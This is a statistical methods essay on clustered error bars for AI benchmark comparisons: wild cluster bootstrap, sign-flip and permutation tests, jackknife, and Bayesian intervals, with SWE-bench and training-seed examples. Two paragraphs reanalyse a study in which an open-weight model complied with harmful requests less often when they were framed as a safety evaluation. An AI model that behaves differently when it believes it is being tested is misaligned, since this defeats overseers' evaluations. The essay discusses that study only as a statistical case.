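*DeltaScience* (2026) has a suitable design for newer agents, with 11 configurations that each attempted 65 scientific tasks five times. It reports run variance separately from a paired bootstrap over tasks, which distinguished 45 of the 55 pairs of configurations. *PhysDesignBench* (2026) likewise gives one interval with its 26 engineering tasks held fixed and another with the tasks resampled. But it repeats runs for only one agent, so it can't show how much question noise would cancel when two agents are compared on the same tasks. All these runs use a single trained copy of each model, so they leave out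 training-seed variance.

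## What few or unequal clusters do to the wild cluster bootstrap

A benchmark with hundreds of questions can still have few clusters. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from 12 code repositories, and laboratories that repeat training often use only three seeds. Clusters can also differ greatly in size. Django supplies 231 of the 500 tasks, and Flask supplies one.

The exact guarantee for sign flips requires symmetric cluster totals and no other coefficients to estimate. Otherwise, the evidence comes from simulations and large-sample theory.

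### Simulations with 5 to 30 clusters

In *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008) simulated data in which the null hypothesis was true and counted how often each test rejected it at the 5% level. Each data set had 5 to 30 clusters of 30 observations. The explanatory variable and the error each had a part shared by the whole cluster and a part specific to the observation, and the two parts had equal variance. With 1,000 data sets per setting, an estimated rejection rate near 5% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points.

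| Test | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups | 30 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error that ignores groups | 42.6% | 47.9% | 49.0% | 47.2% |
| Clustered standard error | 19.5% | 13.2% | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| Jackknife standard error | 8.8% | 8.4% | 7.2% | 5.7% |
| Cluster bootstrap, used for a standard error | 15.2% | 12.2% | 9.6% | 7.2% |
| Cluster bootstrap of the t-statistic | 8.1% | 8.2% | 7.3% | 5.4% |
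| Wild cluster bootstrap of the t-statistic | 5.4% | 6.2% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

The tests based on a standard error reject too often partly because they all use the normal curve's cut-off of 1.96. In a separate run with ten groups, a cut-off from the t distribution with eight degrees of freedom lowered the rejection rate from 12.9% to 8.2% for the clustered standard error and from 9.0% to 5.4% for the jackknife. The jackknife's lower rate is about the same as the wild cluster bootstrap's 5.5%.

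The cluster bootstrap can also reject a true null too rarely. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller took real wage data for US states and invented a law that half of the states adopted. With six states, the cluster bootstrap of the t-statistic rejected the true null only 0.6% of the time, compared with 10.9% for the clustered standard error and 6.7% for the wild cluster bootstrap. Many of the drawn samples contained only one state with the law, or only one without it. The regression fits such a state perfectly, so its residuals are zero and the standard error is far too small. This makes the t-statistics from those samples so large that the real one rarely looks extreme by comparison. The wild cluster bootstrap avoids this problem because every artificial data set contains all six states.

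A test can have the correct error rate and still have little power. When Cameron, Gelbach and Miller added a true effect of about 2% on wages, the wild cluster bootstrap detected it 11% of the time with six states and 25% with 50.

### What large-sample theory covers

Djogbenou, MacKinnon and Nielsen (2019) studied how the wild cluster bootstrap behaves as the number of clusters grows. Canay and colleagues cite their analysis as a reason to bootstrap the t-statistic. The analysis suits a reading test with hundreds of passages but offers little guidance for a benchmark with six repositories.

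Canay and colleagues instead keep the number of clusters fixed and let the number of observations in each cluster grow. If dependence within clusters is weak enough, the central limit theorem applies inside each cluster, so under the null the distribution of each cluster's total approaches a normal distribution centred on zero. Normal distributions are symmetric whatever their variance, so flipping signs is valid in the limit even if individual observations are skewed.

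If the regression has other coefficients, the clusters must also resemble one another. Errors in estimating those coefficients affect the residuals in every cluster, and the test keeps its error rate if the effect has the same form in each. This requires the variable under test to have the same relationship to the other variables in every cluster. The part of it that the other variables don't explain must also have the same pattern of variances and correlations in every cluster, up to a scale factor.

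In simulations with five clusters of 50 observations and a nominal level of 10%, the test on the raw estimate rejected 9.9% of true nulls when the clusters were similar enough. In two designs where they were not, it rejected 13.9% and 17.7%. In one of these two designs, leaving out the separate intercept for each cluster raised the rate to 37.2%, and using the t-statistic instead of the raw estimate then lowered it to 18.6%.

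A comparison of two mean scores on the same questions always meets the similarity condition, because the regression for paired differences has only one explanatory variable, the constant 1, which is the same in every family. The condition can fail if the analyst adds a variable such as question length, which may vary widely in one repository and hardly at all in another.

Another of their conditions, that the true effect is the same in every cluster, is harder to meet. Suppose A beats B by 20 points on one repository's bugs and loses by 20 points on another's. Adding more bugs from each repository would make these two differences clearer, not make the repository totals look like noise around zero. Yet such lasting differences are the main reason to cluster by repository. The central limit theorem doesn't guarantee symmetry here, so the analyst has to assume that A's advantage varies symmetrically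 across repositories.

### One repository with most of the questions

MacKinnon and Webb (2014), in *Wild Bootstrap Inference for Wildly Different Cluster Sizes*, tested a rule of thumb among economists that about 42 clusters are enough for clustered standard errors. They divided 2,000 observations among 50 clusters in proportion to the populations of US states, so the smallest cluster had 4 observations and the largest had 242. The test with a clustered standard error and a t distribution rejected true null hypotheses between 6% and 10.7% of the time, depending on the correlations within clusters. The wild cluster bootstrap rejected them between 5.0% and 5.3% of the time.

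Replacing the number of clusters with a smaller "effective" number that allows for unequal sizes often overcorrected. In one setting the effective number was about 6 instead of 50, and the test rejected only 1.7% of true null hypotheses.

The clustered standard error is unreliable when clusters differ greatly in size. Suppose one repository has 100 bugs and five others have 10 each. Model A solves 20 more bugs than B in the large repository, one more in each of three small ones, and one fewer in each of the other two. A therefore leads by 21 bugs out of 150, or 14 percentage points. With the correction for the number of clusters, the clustered standard error is 5.1 points, and the t distribution with five degrees of freedom gives a p-value of 0.040.

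That result comes almost entirely from one repository. The large repository supplies two thirds of the bugs, so it pulls the overall average towards its own. If A's lead there matched the average of 14 points, A would be 14 bugs ahead, so its actual lead of 20 bugs counts as a deviation of only 6.

Sign flips use the full 20. The artificial total is at least as far from zero as the real one whenever the five small repositories, taken together, favour the same model as the large one. This happens in exactly half the sign patterns, so the p-value is 0.50. Using the t-statistic instead of the total gives the same answer. The data show that A is better on one large repository but give little evidence about repositories in general.

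### Clusters that contain only one model

The wild cluster bootstrap is much less reliable when the variable under test is constant within each cluster and only a few clusters have one of its values. Economists run into this problem when only one or two states adopt a law, and they call those states the treated clusters. In AI evaluation it arises when the clusters are training seeds, because all answers from one trained copy belong to the same method.

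Suppose a laboratory trains method A once and method B 13 times, and compares their average scores on a fixed set of questions. If the variance between training seeds is T for both methods, the true variance of the difference is T + T/13. But the single run of A equals its own average, so A contributes nothing to the clustered standard error. The estimated variance is therefore only about T/13, and the standard error is about a quarter of what it should be.

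MacKinnon and Webb (2016) explain in *The Subcluster Wild Bootstrap for Few (Treated) Clusters* why the bootstrap cannot repair this. If the analyst imposes the null, A's residual contains nearly the whole observed difference. Flipping its sign produces artificial t-statistics close to the observed one or its negative, so the observed value rarely looks extreme and the test almost never rejects. If the analyst does not impose the null, A's residual averages zero, so the artificial data contain no variation from A's training and the test rejects far too often.

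MacKinnon and Webb simulated 14 clusters of 200 observations and varied the number of treated clusters:

| Treated clusters (of 14) | Null imposed | Null not imposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost never rejects | Rejects far too often |
| 2 | Rejects much too rarely | Rejects too often |
| 3 | Close to 5% | Rejects too often |
| 6 to 8 | Rejects slightly too often | Close to 5% |

They call the good result for three treated clusters a coincidence that would disappear with a different total number of clusters. Having only a few untreated clusters causes the same problems. They advise comparing the p-values from the two versions, because if these differ substantially, at least one version must be seriously misleading.

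Unequal cluster sizes make the problem worse. In the 2014 experiments with 50 state-sized clusters, the test with the null imposed rejected far too often when the treated group was two to six of the largest states. MacKinnon and Webb suggest that when clusters are equal in size and treatment starts partway through the data, the method is probably safe with at least eight treated and eight untreated clusters, and likely to mislead with four or fewer treated clusters.

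Pairing models within questions avoids the problem of a small treated group. If A and B both attempt every bug, every repository contains answers from both models, so no repository is purely treated or untreated. The number of repositories and the symmetry of their totals still matter.

### Three training seeds against three

The problem returns when three separately trained copies of A are compared with three of B, but it is milder because the split is equal. The six clusters are the same size and have only 64 sign patterns, so the error rates can be calculated directly.

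With the null imposed, the p-value falls to 2/64, or 0.031, only if all three copies of one method score above the average of the six and all three copies of the other score below it. Any other result gives at least 4/64, or 0.0625. If the two methods are equally good and all six scores come from the same normal curve, such a separation happens by chance 5.3% of the time. The same assumptions give approximate rates for the version that does not impose the null:

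| Nominal level | Null imposed | Null not imposed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3% | about 4% |
| 1% | 0% | about 2% |

The wild cluster bootstrap therefore shows its usual pattern, rejecting too rarely with the null imposed and too often without it, at the 1% level but not at the 5% level. The 5.3% rate also depends on the two methods having equally noisy training. If only one method's scores vary between seeds, the rate rises to 8.8%.

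A permutation test is exact for this design because, if the two methods produce scores with the same distribution, all 20 ways of dividing the six scores into two groups of three are equally likely. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10. With four copies of each method, there are 70 divisions and the smallest p-value is 0.029. A laboratory that wants a significant result at the 5% level without assuming normally distributed scores needs at least four copies of each method.

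### Other tests for few clusters

The jackknife standard error leaves out each cluster in turn and measures how much the estimate changes:

SE(jackknife) = √[ (G − 1)/G × Σ(d̄₋g − d̄)² ],

where G is the number of clusters and d̄₋g is the average difference without cluster g. In the example with one large repository, leaving out that repository cuts A's lead from 14 points to 2. The jackknife standard error is 11 points, more than twice the clustered one, and the p-value rises from 0.040 to 0.27. The jackknife requires no random draws, and it also shows which repository the result depends on. It still needs a t distribution rather than the normal curve.

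In 2007, Ibragimov and Müller proposed an even simpler method, which Cameron, Gelbach and Miller describe but do not test. The analyst estimates the effect separately in each cluster and applies an ordinary t-test to the estimates. For paired differences, the estimates are the family averages. In the twelve-question example, this gives the same p-value as the clustered formula, 0.060, because the families are the same size. In the example with one large repository, the average of the six repository differences is 5 points instead of 14, with a p-value of 0.36. The method weights repositories equally, so it estimates the average difference across repositories rather than across bugs.

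With training seeds, no cluster contains both methods, so the analyst cannot estimate the difference within each cluster. The natural substitute is a two-sample t-test on the copies' average scores. With three copies per method, the test has four degrees of freedom, and it is exact if the scores are normally distributed with equal variances. But if the standard deviation between seeds is 2 points, A's lead must be at least about 4.5 points to be significant at the 5% level.

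For few treated clusters, MacKinnon and Webb also suggest keeping the clustered standard error but giving each observation its own random weight, instead of one weight per cluster. This removes the correlation within clusters from the artificial data. But if all clusters are the same size, the standard error is too small by about the same factor in the real and artificial data, so the factor cancels when the test compares t-statistics. In the simulations with 14 clusters, this test's error rate stayed close to 5% even with a single treated cluster.

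Trained copies that answer the same questions form clusters of equal size, but the method also requires the noise in individual observations to indicate how noisy each cluster is. Right-or-wrong marks don't meet this requirement, because at 75% accuracy a mark has a variance of about 0.19 whether the training is stable or erratic. With one copy of A, using the test would in effect mean assuming that A's training is about as stable as B's, and no statistical method can check that from a single copy.

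### Repositories on the SWE-bench leaderboard

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) used the wild cluster bootstrap to check an analysis of the winner's curse on leaderboards. The top score tends to be too high because ranking by score selects lucky systems as well as good ones. They resample the tasks, rerank the systems each time, and estimate how much luck inflates the winner's score. They also report the middle 80% of each system's bootstrap ranks as its range of plausible ranks. Neighbouring systems are in the same tier if their ranges all share at least one rank.

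The main analysis treats tasks as independent. For the check, Xu and colleagues take each repository's total deviation from a system's average score and multiply it by a weight drawn from Webb's six-point distribution. Each repository's weight is the same for all systems.

| Benchmark | Repositories | Winner's correction in points: by task | By repository | Systems in leading tier: by task | By repository |
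|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 12 | 1.12 | 1.16 | 13 | 4 |
| SWE-bench Bash-only | 12 | 1.09 | 0.86 | 6 | 4 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 12 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 5 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 41 | 1.50 | 1.72 | 9 | 7 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 11 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 4 | 3 |

On Verified, switching from the task bootstrap to the repository bootstrap barely changes the correction, but it shrinks the leading tier from 13 of the 173 systems to 4. It would be surprising if allowing for dependence within repositories made the ranking so much clearer, and the two bootstraps also differ in sample size. The repository bootstrap resamples at full size. The task bootstrap draws only 268 of the 500 tasks each time, because a full-size bootstrap is unreliable for rankings when systems are nearly tied. Xu and colleagues scale the correction back to 500 tasks, but not the ranks. Average scores over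 268 tasks scatter 1.37 times as widely as averages over 500, so the task bootstrap's ranks scatter more too.

The repository version also underestimates the scatter, because it measures deviations from each system's own average, which Django heavily influences. If tasks were independent, the variance it reproduces would on average be the true variance multiplied by 1 − Σw², where w is each repository's share of the tasks. For Verified this factor is 0.74, which makes the standard deviation 14% too small. Together with the difference in sample size, this would make scores scatter about 1.6 times as widely in the task bootstrap as in the repository version, even if repositories had no effect. The fall from 13 systems to 4 is therefore weak evidence about clustering. Running the task bootstrap at full size on the same data would show how much of the fall comes from the sample size.

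The result for Tau2 Telecom, a set of 114 customer-service scenarios in three subcategories, is harder to explain away. Clustering by subcategory raises the winner's correction from 0.18 to 1.05 points and lowers the leader's share of first places from 94.3% to 75.5%. The smaller draws in the task bootstrap would raise that share, so the scores probably do depend on the subcategory, though three subcategory totals are too few to measure how strongly.

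Xu and colleagues call these comparisons "stress tests" and point out that their theorem, which assumes independent tasks, does not show that the repository version is accurate. Canay and colleagues' result for few clusters doesn't cover that version either, because the result requires weights of plus or minus one and an imposed null. With three subcategories, Webb's weights give 216 combinations instead of 8, but all of them reuse the same three totals.

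## What unequal variances and right-or-wrong scoring do to the intervals

Unequal variances alone do little harm to the intervals from any of the main methods. Skewed differences between models do more harm, as do questions on which the scores don't vary. So although right-or-wrong scores have unequal variances, and statisticians first developed the wild bootstrap to handle these, they are little reason to prefer it.

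### Why unequal variances do little harm

The wild bootstrap preserves differences in noise between observations. Kline and Santos (2010), in *A Score Based Approach to Wild Bootstrap Inference*, explain why that is enough in large samples. The spread of a regression estimate depends on the errors only through a weighted sum of their squares, which the random weights preserve on average. The method therefore stays valid even if the regression model is wrong in other ways. With few families, the sign-flip test needs symmetry but not equal variances.

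Miller's formulas and the cluster bootstrap also still work with unequal variances, for a simpler reason. When the questions are a random sample, each question's variance is sampled along with it, so stable and volatile questions are draws from the same distribution. These methods require only that and enough clusters.

### One run per model guarantees symmetry

Suppose two models, A and B, each attempt every question once, and the questions are independent draws from a wider population. The paired difference on a question is 1 if only A succeeds, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. If the true average difference is zero, 1 and −1 must be equally likely. The distribution is therefore symmetric around zero, and the sign-flip test is exact for any number of questions.

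In this case it is the same as the exact McNemar test, which uses only the questions on which the models disagree. If A alone solves 15 questions and B alone solves 5, the p-value is 0.041, whether the benchmark has 50 questions or 5,000.

When scores are averaged over several runs, the paired differences are no longer guaranteed to be symmetric when the true difference is zero. Suppose that model A always succeeds and model B succeeds half the time on 20% of questions, B always succeeds and A never does on another 10%, and the two always score the same on the rest. The true difference is 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1, or zero. With one run each, the paired difference is 1 on 10% of questions and −1 on 10%, which is symmetric. With very many runs, it is 0.5 on 20% and −1 on 10%, which is not. Grouping questions into families has a similar effect, because a family's total can take many values even with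 one run per question.

Averaging runs still helps because it reduces noise. The central limit theorem makes mild asymmetry unimportant when there are hundreds of independent questions, but asymmetry can matter a great deal when there are few families.

### When A usually wins by a little and sometimes loses by a lot

Suppose A beats B by 0.1 in 90% of question families and loses by 0.9 in the other 10%, perhaps because A cannot use one common testing tool. The true average difference is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Suppose also that each family has enough questions and runs that its average has almost no noise.

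An evaluator who samples ten families has a 0.9¹⁰ chance, or 35%, of drawing only families that A wins. All ten totals are then positive and equal. Only two of the 1,024 sign patterns give a result that extreme, so the p-value is 0.002, and the evaluator wrongly concludes with great confidence that A is better on average.

The cluster bootstrap fails on the same samples. When A wins all ten families, every artificial benchmark consists of families with a difference of 0.1, so the interval runs from 0.1 to 0.1. Over all possible samples of ten families, the 95% intervals from both methods contain the true difference only about 65% of the time. The clustered standard error is also zero when A wins all ten. Mammen's weights, which preserve skewness, don't help because these samples have none.

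More families solve the problem slowly:

| Sampled families | Samples with only wins for A | Sign-flip test rejects the true null at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 35% |
| 30 | 4% | 19% |
| 100 | Almost none | 7% |

With 30 families, most of the errors come from samples with 29 small wins and one large loss. The loss cancels only nine of the wins, and the p-value is 0.031.

An evaluator can avoid the symmetry assumption by using Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only that the families are independent and that each difference lies between −1 and 1. But the resulting interval is very wide. For ten families, it is plus or minus 0.86 around the observed average.

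The p-value of 0.002 is still good evidence that A leads in most families, which is true here. If A led in only half of all families, it would rarely win ten out of ten. But the sample gives little information about the average difference, which depends on how badly A does in the families it loses.

### Ceilings, floors and questions that carry no information

If both models always solve a question, or neither ever does, its paired difference is zero. Flipping the sign of zero changes nothing, so the question adds no sign patterns to the test. In the twelve-question example, three questions have a difference of zero. A test that treats the questions as independent therefore has 2⁹ = 512 distinct patterns instead of 4,096, and its smallest possible p-value is 0.004 instead of 0.0005.

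On a benchmark that is very easy or very hard for both models, a few volatile clusters can determine the whole result. In the extreme case, the models always tie on five of six families and only the sixth varies. However large the difference in the sixth, the t-statistic is exactly 1 or −1 and the sign-flip p-value is 1, so neither test can ever find a difference.

Burnat and Davidson (2026) come close to this situation in a small safety study, *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*. They gave language models 20 requests and described each one as part of a safety evaluation, as a message from a live user, or neutrally. OLMo-3-Instruct complied with harmful requests 3.6 points less often under the evaluation wording than under the live-user wording (p = 0.024). But all the evidence for this difference comes from six requests, because the other 14 showed no difference.

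All six differences have the same sign, so an exact test gives a p-value of 2/64, or 0.031. The published 0.024 is lower than any exact sign-based test could give with six nonzero differences, so it presumably comes from a normal approximation. The result is still significant at the 5% level, but one tie more or fewer could change that. With five nonzero differences, for example, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0625.

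### The effective number of clusters

The number of clusters overstates the evidence when a few of them supply most of the variance. Let γ_g be cluster g's contribution to the variance of the estimate. A common definition of the effective number of clusters is

G* = (Σ γ_g)² / Σ γ_g².

If all G clusters contribute equally, G* equals G. If one cluster supplies all the variance, G* is 1.

A family's contribution depends on how strongly the results on its questions are correlated. A family of n_g questions contributes in proportion to n_g if the results are independent, and to n_g² if the questions always succeed or fail together. For the 12 repositories of SWE-bench Verified, G* is about 3.9 in the independent case and 1.4 when each repository's tasks succeed or fail together. For the earlier example with one repository of 100 bugs and five of 10, G* is 2.1 and 1.1 respectively.

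G* can be smaller than G even when all families are the same size, because the gap between two models may still vary more in some families than in others. Substituting the squared family totals for γ_g gives a rough estimate of G*. In the twelve-question example, the totals in thirds are 3, 2, 1, 1, −1 and 3, so the estimate is 25²/181, or about 3.5, compared with six actual families.

*Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022) proposes a related check, which measures each cluster's leverage, or its potential to pull the estimate towards itself. For a simple average over questions, a cluster's leverage is its share of the questions, so Django has a leverage of 46% on SWE-bench Verified. When there are reasonably many clusters and they don't differ much, the wild cluster bootstrap and the t distribution often give very similar results. A low effective number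 of clusters or a dominant cluster is a sign that the results may differ. But the effective number is better used as a warning than as a replacement for G in the t distribution, because substituting it for G overcorrected in MacKinnon and Webb's simulations.

### Unequal numbers of runs and families of different sizes

Unequal numbers of runs can create the same asymmetry as rare large losses, even when the models are equally accurate. Suppose A and B both have a 90% chance of solving every question, and the evaluator runs the expensive model A once per question and the cheap model B many times. B's average is then close to 0.9 on every question, while A scores either 1 or 0. The paired difference is 0.1 on nine-tenths of questions and −0.9 on the rest, as in the earlier example. On ten questions, the sign-flip test wrongly favours A 35% of the time. Giving both models the same number of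 runs prevents this.

Running some questions more often than others can also change the quantity being estimated. Suppose two models score equally on the easy half of the questions, and model A leads by 0.3 on the hard half. The average gap over questions is 0.15. If an evaluator runs each hard question nine times and each easy one once, then pools all the attempts, the gap becomes 0.27. Averaging the runs of each question first corrects this, but changing the bootstrap does not, because the error bar is still centred on the wrong number.

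Family sizes raise a similar issue when they are linked to the gap. If A leads by 10 points in families of 100 questions and trails by 10 points in families of 10, and both kinds are equally common, the average gap is zero over families but about 8 points in A's favour over questions. Either average can be the right target, but a test of one can't be used to draw conclusions about the other.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on SWE-bench Verified by repeatedly drawing 40 tasks from a few repositories. Every repository with enough tasks had the same chance of selection. Scores on these samples averaged 3 to 4 points below the scores on all 500 tasks. Reweighting the tasks by difficulty removed most of the gap.

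### Coverage on small right-or-wrong benchmarks

Bowyer and colleagues tested intervals on simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 data sets for each accuracy and size. With 100 independent questions, the usual 95% interval covered the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Coverage was worse on smaller benchmarks, and the ordinary bootstrap also fell short of 95%. On a real tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, some of the usual intervals had zero width and others extended beyond 0% or 100%.

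For a single model and independent questions, two simple alternatives had close to the right coverage. The Wilson interval contains every accuracy θ that satisfies

|θ̂ − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √[ θ(1 − θ)/N ],

where θ̂ is the observed accuracy and N the number of questions. The usual interval computes the standard error at θ̂, which makes it zero when every answer is correct. Wilson's computes it at each candidate value θ, much as the restricted wild bootstrap imposes the null hypothesis before it measures the noise. For a model that answers ten out of ten questions correctly, the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%. The other alternative is a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely. It gives almost the same range.

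When questions were clustered, the ordinary intervals and those from Miller's clustered formula both contained the true value too rarely on small benchmarks. Only the intervals from a Bayesian beta-binomial model with a separate success rate for each cluster had the right coverage at every benchmark size. Bayesian intervals also did best on paired comparisons of two models, although the usual paired interval did about as well when the two models were equally good.

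These results favour the Bayesian methods partly because the simulated data in the main experiments come from the same distributions that the Bayesian model assumes. Under that condition, a Bayesian interval automatically has the right average coverage. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions of accuracy and several fixed values. The clustered model still performed well, but the clusters' success rates followed a beta distribution in these tests too.

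The simulated clustering is also unusually strong. The intraclass correlation is 1/(d + 1), where d is random with a median of 0.69, so the median correlation is 0.59, close to Miller's estimate for DROP. Values below 0.1 almost never occur. Many real benchmarks have much weaker clustering, especially for paired differences. The comparison also leaves out the wild cluster bootstrap and uses the normal curve for the clustered formula, so it doesn't show how the best methods for few clusters would have done.

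### Two analyses in which resampling broke down

Burnat and Davidson also fitted a logistic regression to test whether OLMo-3's later training had changed its response to the evaluation wording. They compared the instruction-trained model with the base model it came from, using the 20 requests as clusters. For harmful compliance, the clustered standard error gave p = 0.025, while a cluster bootstrap of the t-statistic gave p = 0.18. The bootstrap drew requests with replacement and refitted the regression each time, and 26 of the 1,000 refits failed.

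This is because harmful answers were rare and concentrated. The instruction-trained model gave 48 in 840 attempts, 29 of them to a single request. A bootstrap sample leaves out that request 36% of the time. If a sample contains no harmful answers under one wording, the best-fitting log-odds are minus infinity and the fit fails. If it contains almost none, the standard errors are unstable, which distorts the t-statistics.

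Burnat and Davidson treat 0.025 as the main result and note that the effect had the same sign in 99.5% of the bootstrap samples. But the clustered standard error relies on the same 20 requests, dominated by the same single request, so the bootstrap's failure is no reason to trust the standard error. For refusals, which were common, the two methods nearly agreed, with p-values of 0.050 and 0.062.

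The other case is an education study, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), which examined how long students spent on mathematics problems before and after the release of ChatGPT. Among college students, time on word problems, which a chatbot can easily solve, fell by 2.8% per quarter relative to time on graph problems. The estimate was 6 standard errors from zero, and a permutation test also gave p < 0.001, but the wild cluster bootstrap gave a p-value of about 1.0. For response times on unsupervised placement tests, the bootstrap gave p = 0.496, while the other methods again gave p < 0.001.

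Rismanchian and colleagues judge the wild bootstrap uninformative here. They argue that the regression's separate effects for each topic and quarter absorb nearly all the variation, leaving the random weights almost nothing to act on. This explanation is doubtful, because shrinking every residual by the same factor leaves the t-statistic unchanged, and if the variable under test had lost its variation, the clustered standard error would be large. The problem of having few treated clusters does not apply either, since 134 of the 334 college topics are word problems. With hundreds of topics as clusters and a t-statistic of 6, the bootstrap p-value should normally be close to zero, so an error in the set-up is at least as plausible as their explanation. Running the version that does not impose the null would be an easy check.

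Their logistic regression of whether students remembered the material uses 66 test items, and the wild bootstrap did not converge for it. Permutation tests gave p = 0.056 when they shuffled the problem types freely and p = 0.027 when they shuffled them only among items of similar difficulty.

### Wild bootstraps for logistic models

The ordinary wild bootstrap doesn't suit a logistic model because the artificial outcomes it generates are no longer right-or-wrong marks. If the model predicts a 70% chance of success and the answer is wrong, the residual is −0.7. Flipping its sign and adding it back to the prediction gives a mark of 1.4. This doesn't matter for a difference in average scores, which needs only sums. But an analyst who wants to include question length in a logistic model, or to fit a logistic curve of success against task length, needs another approach.

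Kline and Santos reweight scores instead of residuals. Here a score is not a benchmark result but a measure of how strongly one observation pulls on a coefficient. In a logistic model, an observation with mark y, predicted probability p and explanatory variable x has the score (y − p)x. With clusters, the method works as follows:

1. Fit the logistic model once, usually with the null hypothesis imposed, and compute every observation's score.
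2. Add up the scores within each cluster.
3. Multiply each cluster's total by a random weight, such as plus or minus one.
4. Convert the sum of the weighted totals into an approximate change in the coefficient, using the curvature of the original fit, and compute a t-statistic.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 thousands of times and compare the observed t-statistic with the artificial ones.

The analyst fits the model only once, so no refit can fail. Kline and Santos prove that the method is valid in large samples, including with clustered data. In their simulations, versions of it substantially outperformed the usual clustered standard errors and did about as well as slower bootstraps. When the null is imposed on a plain average of paired differences, a family's score is the sum of its differences, so the method reduces to the sign-flip test.

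MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2024), in *Cluster-Robust Jackknife and Bootstrap Inference for Binary Response Models*, find that the standard clustered variance estimator for logistic models can be very unreliable. They propose a cluster jackknife, a faster version that uses the likelihood scores to approximate each refit, and several wild bootstraps based on the same approximation. Their simulations strongly favour the new methods, which are available in the Stata package logitjack.

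A score bootstrap would have avoided Burnat and Davidson's 26 failed refits, which were a computational problem, but it cannot make up for a lack of events. Most of the harmful answers would still have come from one request.

### Simulations on real benchmark data

Simulations with invented distributions can favour whichever method shares their assumptions. Qiu's study avoids this by drawing small benchmarks from large sets of real results and checking how often each interval contains the score on the whole set. One set comes from a small Qwen model that answered each problem in GSM-Symbolic 64 times. GSM-Symbolic turns school mathematics problems into templates and generates many variants of each by changing names and numbers. The other set is the published results of 129 systems on SWE-bench Verified.

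| Benchmark | Families × questions per family | Coverage of the 95% cluster bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic, 100 problems | 100 × 1 | 98% |
| | 50 × 2 | 97% |
| | 20 × 5 | 93% |
| | 10 × 10 | 85% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 40 tasks | 8 × 5 | 91% |
| | 4 × 10 | 82% |
| | 2 × 20 | 53% |
| | 1 × 40 | 0% |

On GSM-Symbolic, intervals that ignored the templates did much worse, with 51% coverage for ten templates. When the bootstrap has only one repository to resample, every artificial benchmark is the same, so the interval has zero width. With two, the interval runs from one repository's average to the other's, and the true score lies between them about half the time. With so few families, the wild cluster bootstrap with the null imposed instead gives an interval that includes every possible value.

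Qiu gets better coverage by estimating the correlation within families from earlier results, then multiplying the ordinary interval's width by the square root of the design effect. Coverage rose to 93–98% on the GSM-Symbolic designs with several variants per template and to 94–95% on SWE-bench, even with a single repository. For planning a SWE-bench evaluation, results from three earlier systems were nearly as useful as results from ten.

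The correction worked less well for pass@16 (the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds), where coverage was 76% with ten templates. It would also be riskier for comparisons between models, because the correlation of paired differences varies a lot from one pair to another.

Qiu tests only the scores of single models and does not include the wild cluster bootstrap. A simulation that could decide between the methods for paired differences would need at least two models, many question families and repeated runs. The whole data set would serve as the population, so the true difference would be known. The researcher would draw 6, 12 or 30 families with replacement, draw the same number of runs for each model, compute each method's interval, and repeat the process thousands of times. The study should report interval width as well as coverage, since an interval from −1 to 1 always covers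 the true difference.

The pairs of models should include some with nearly equal scores and some in which one model fails badly in a few families. The simulation should keep the real differences between the models and check whether each interval contains their average. Researchers sometimes create a true null by randomly swapping the labels A and B within each family, but that would make the data symmetric and guarantee a good result for sign flips.

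Bjarnason and colleagues' published attempts include repeated runs of several models but cover only 12 repositories. GSM-Symbolic has templates from 100 original problems, which could serve as the families. Running a second model 64 times on each of the 5,000 problems that Qiu used would mean generating 320,000 short answers.
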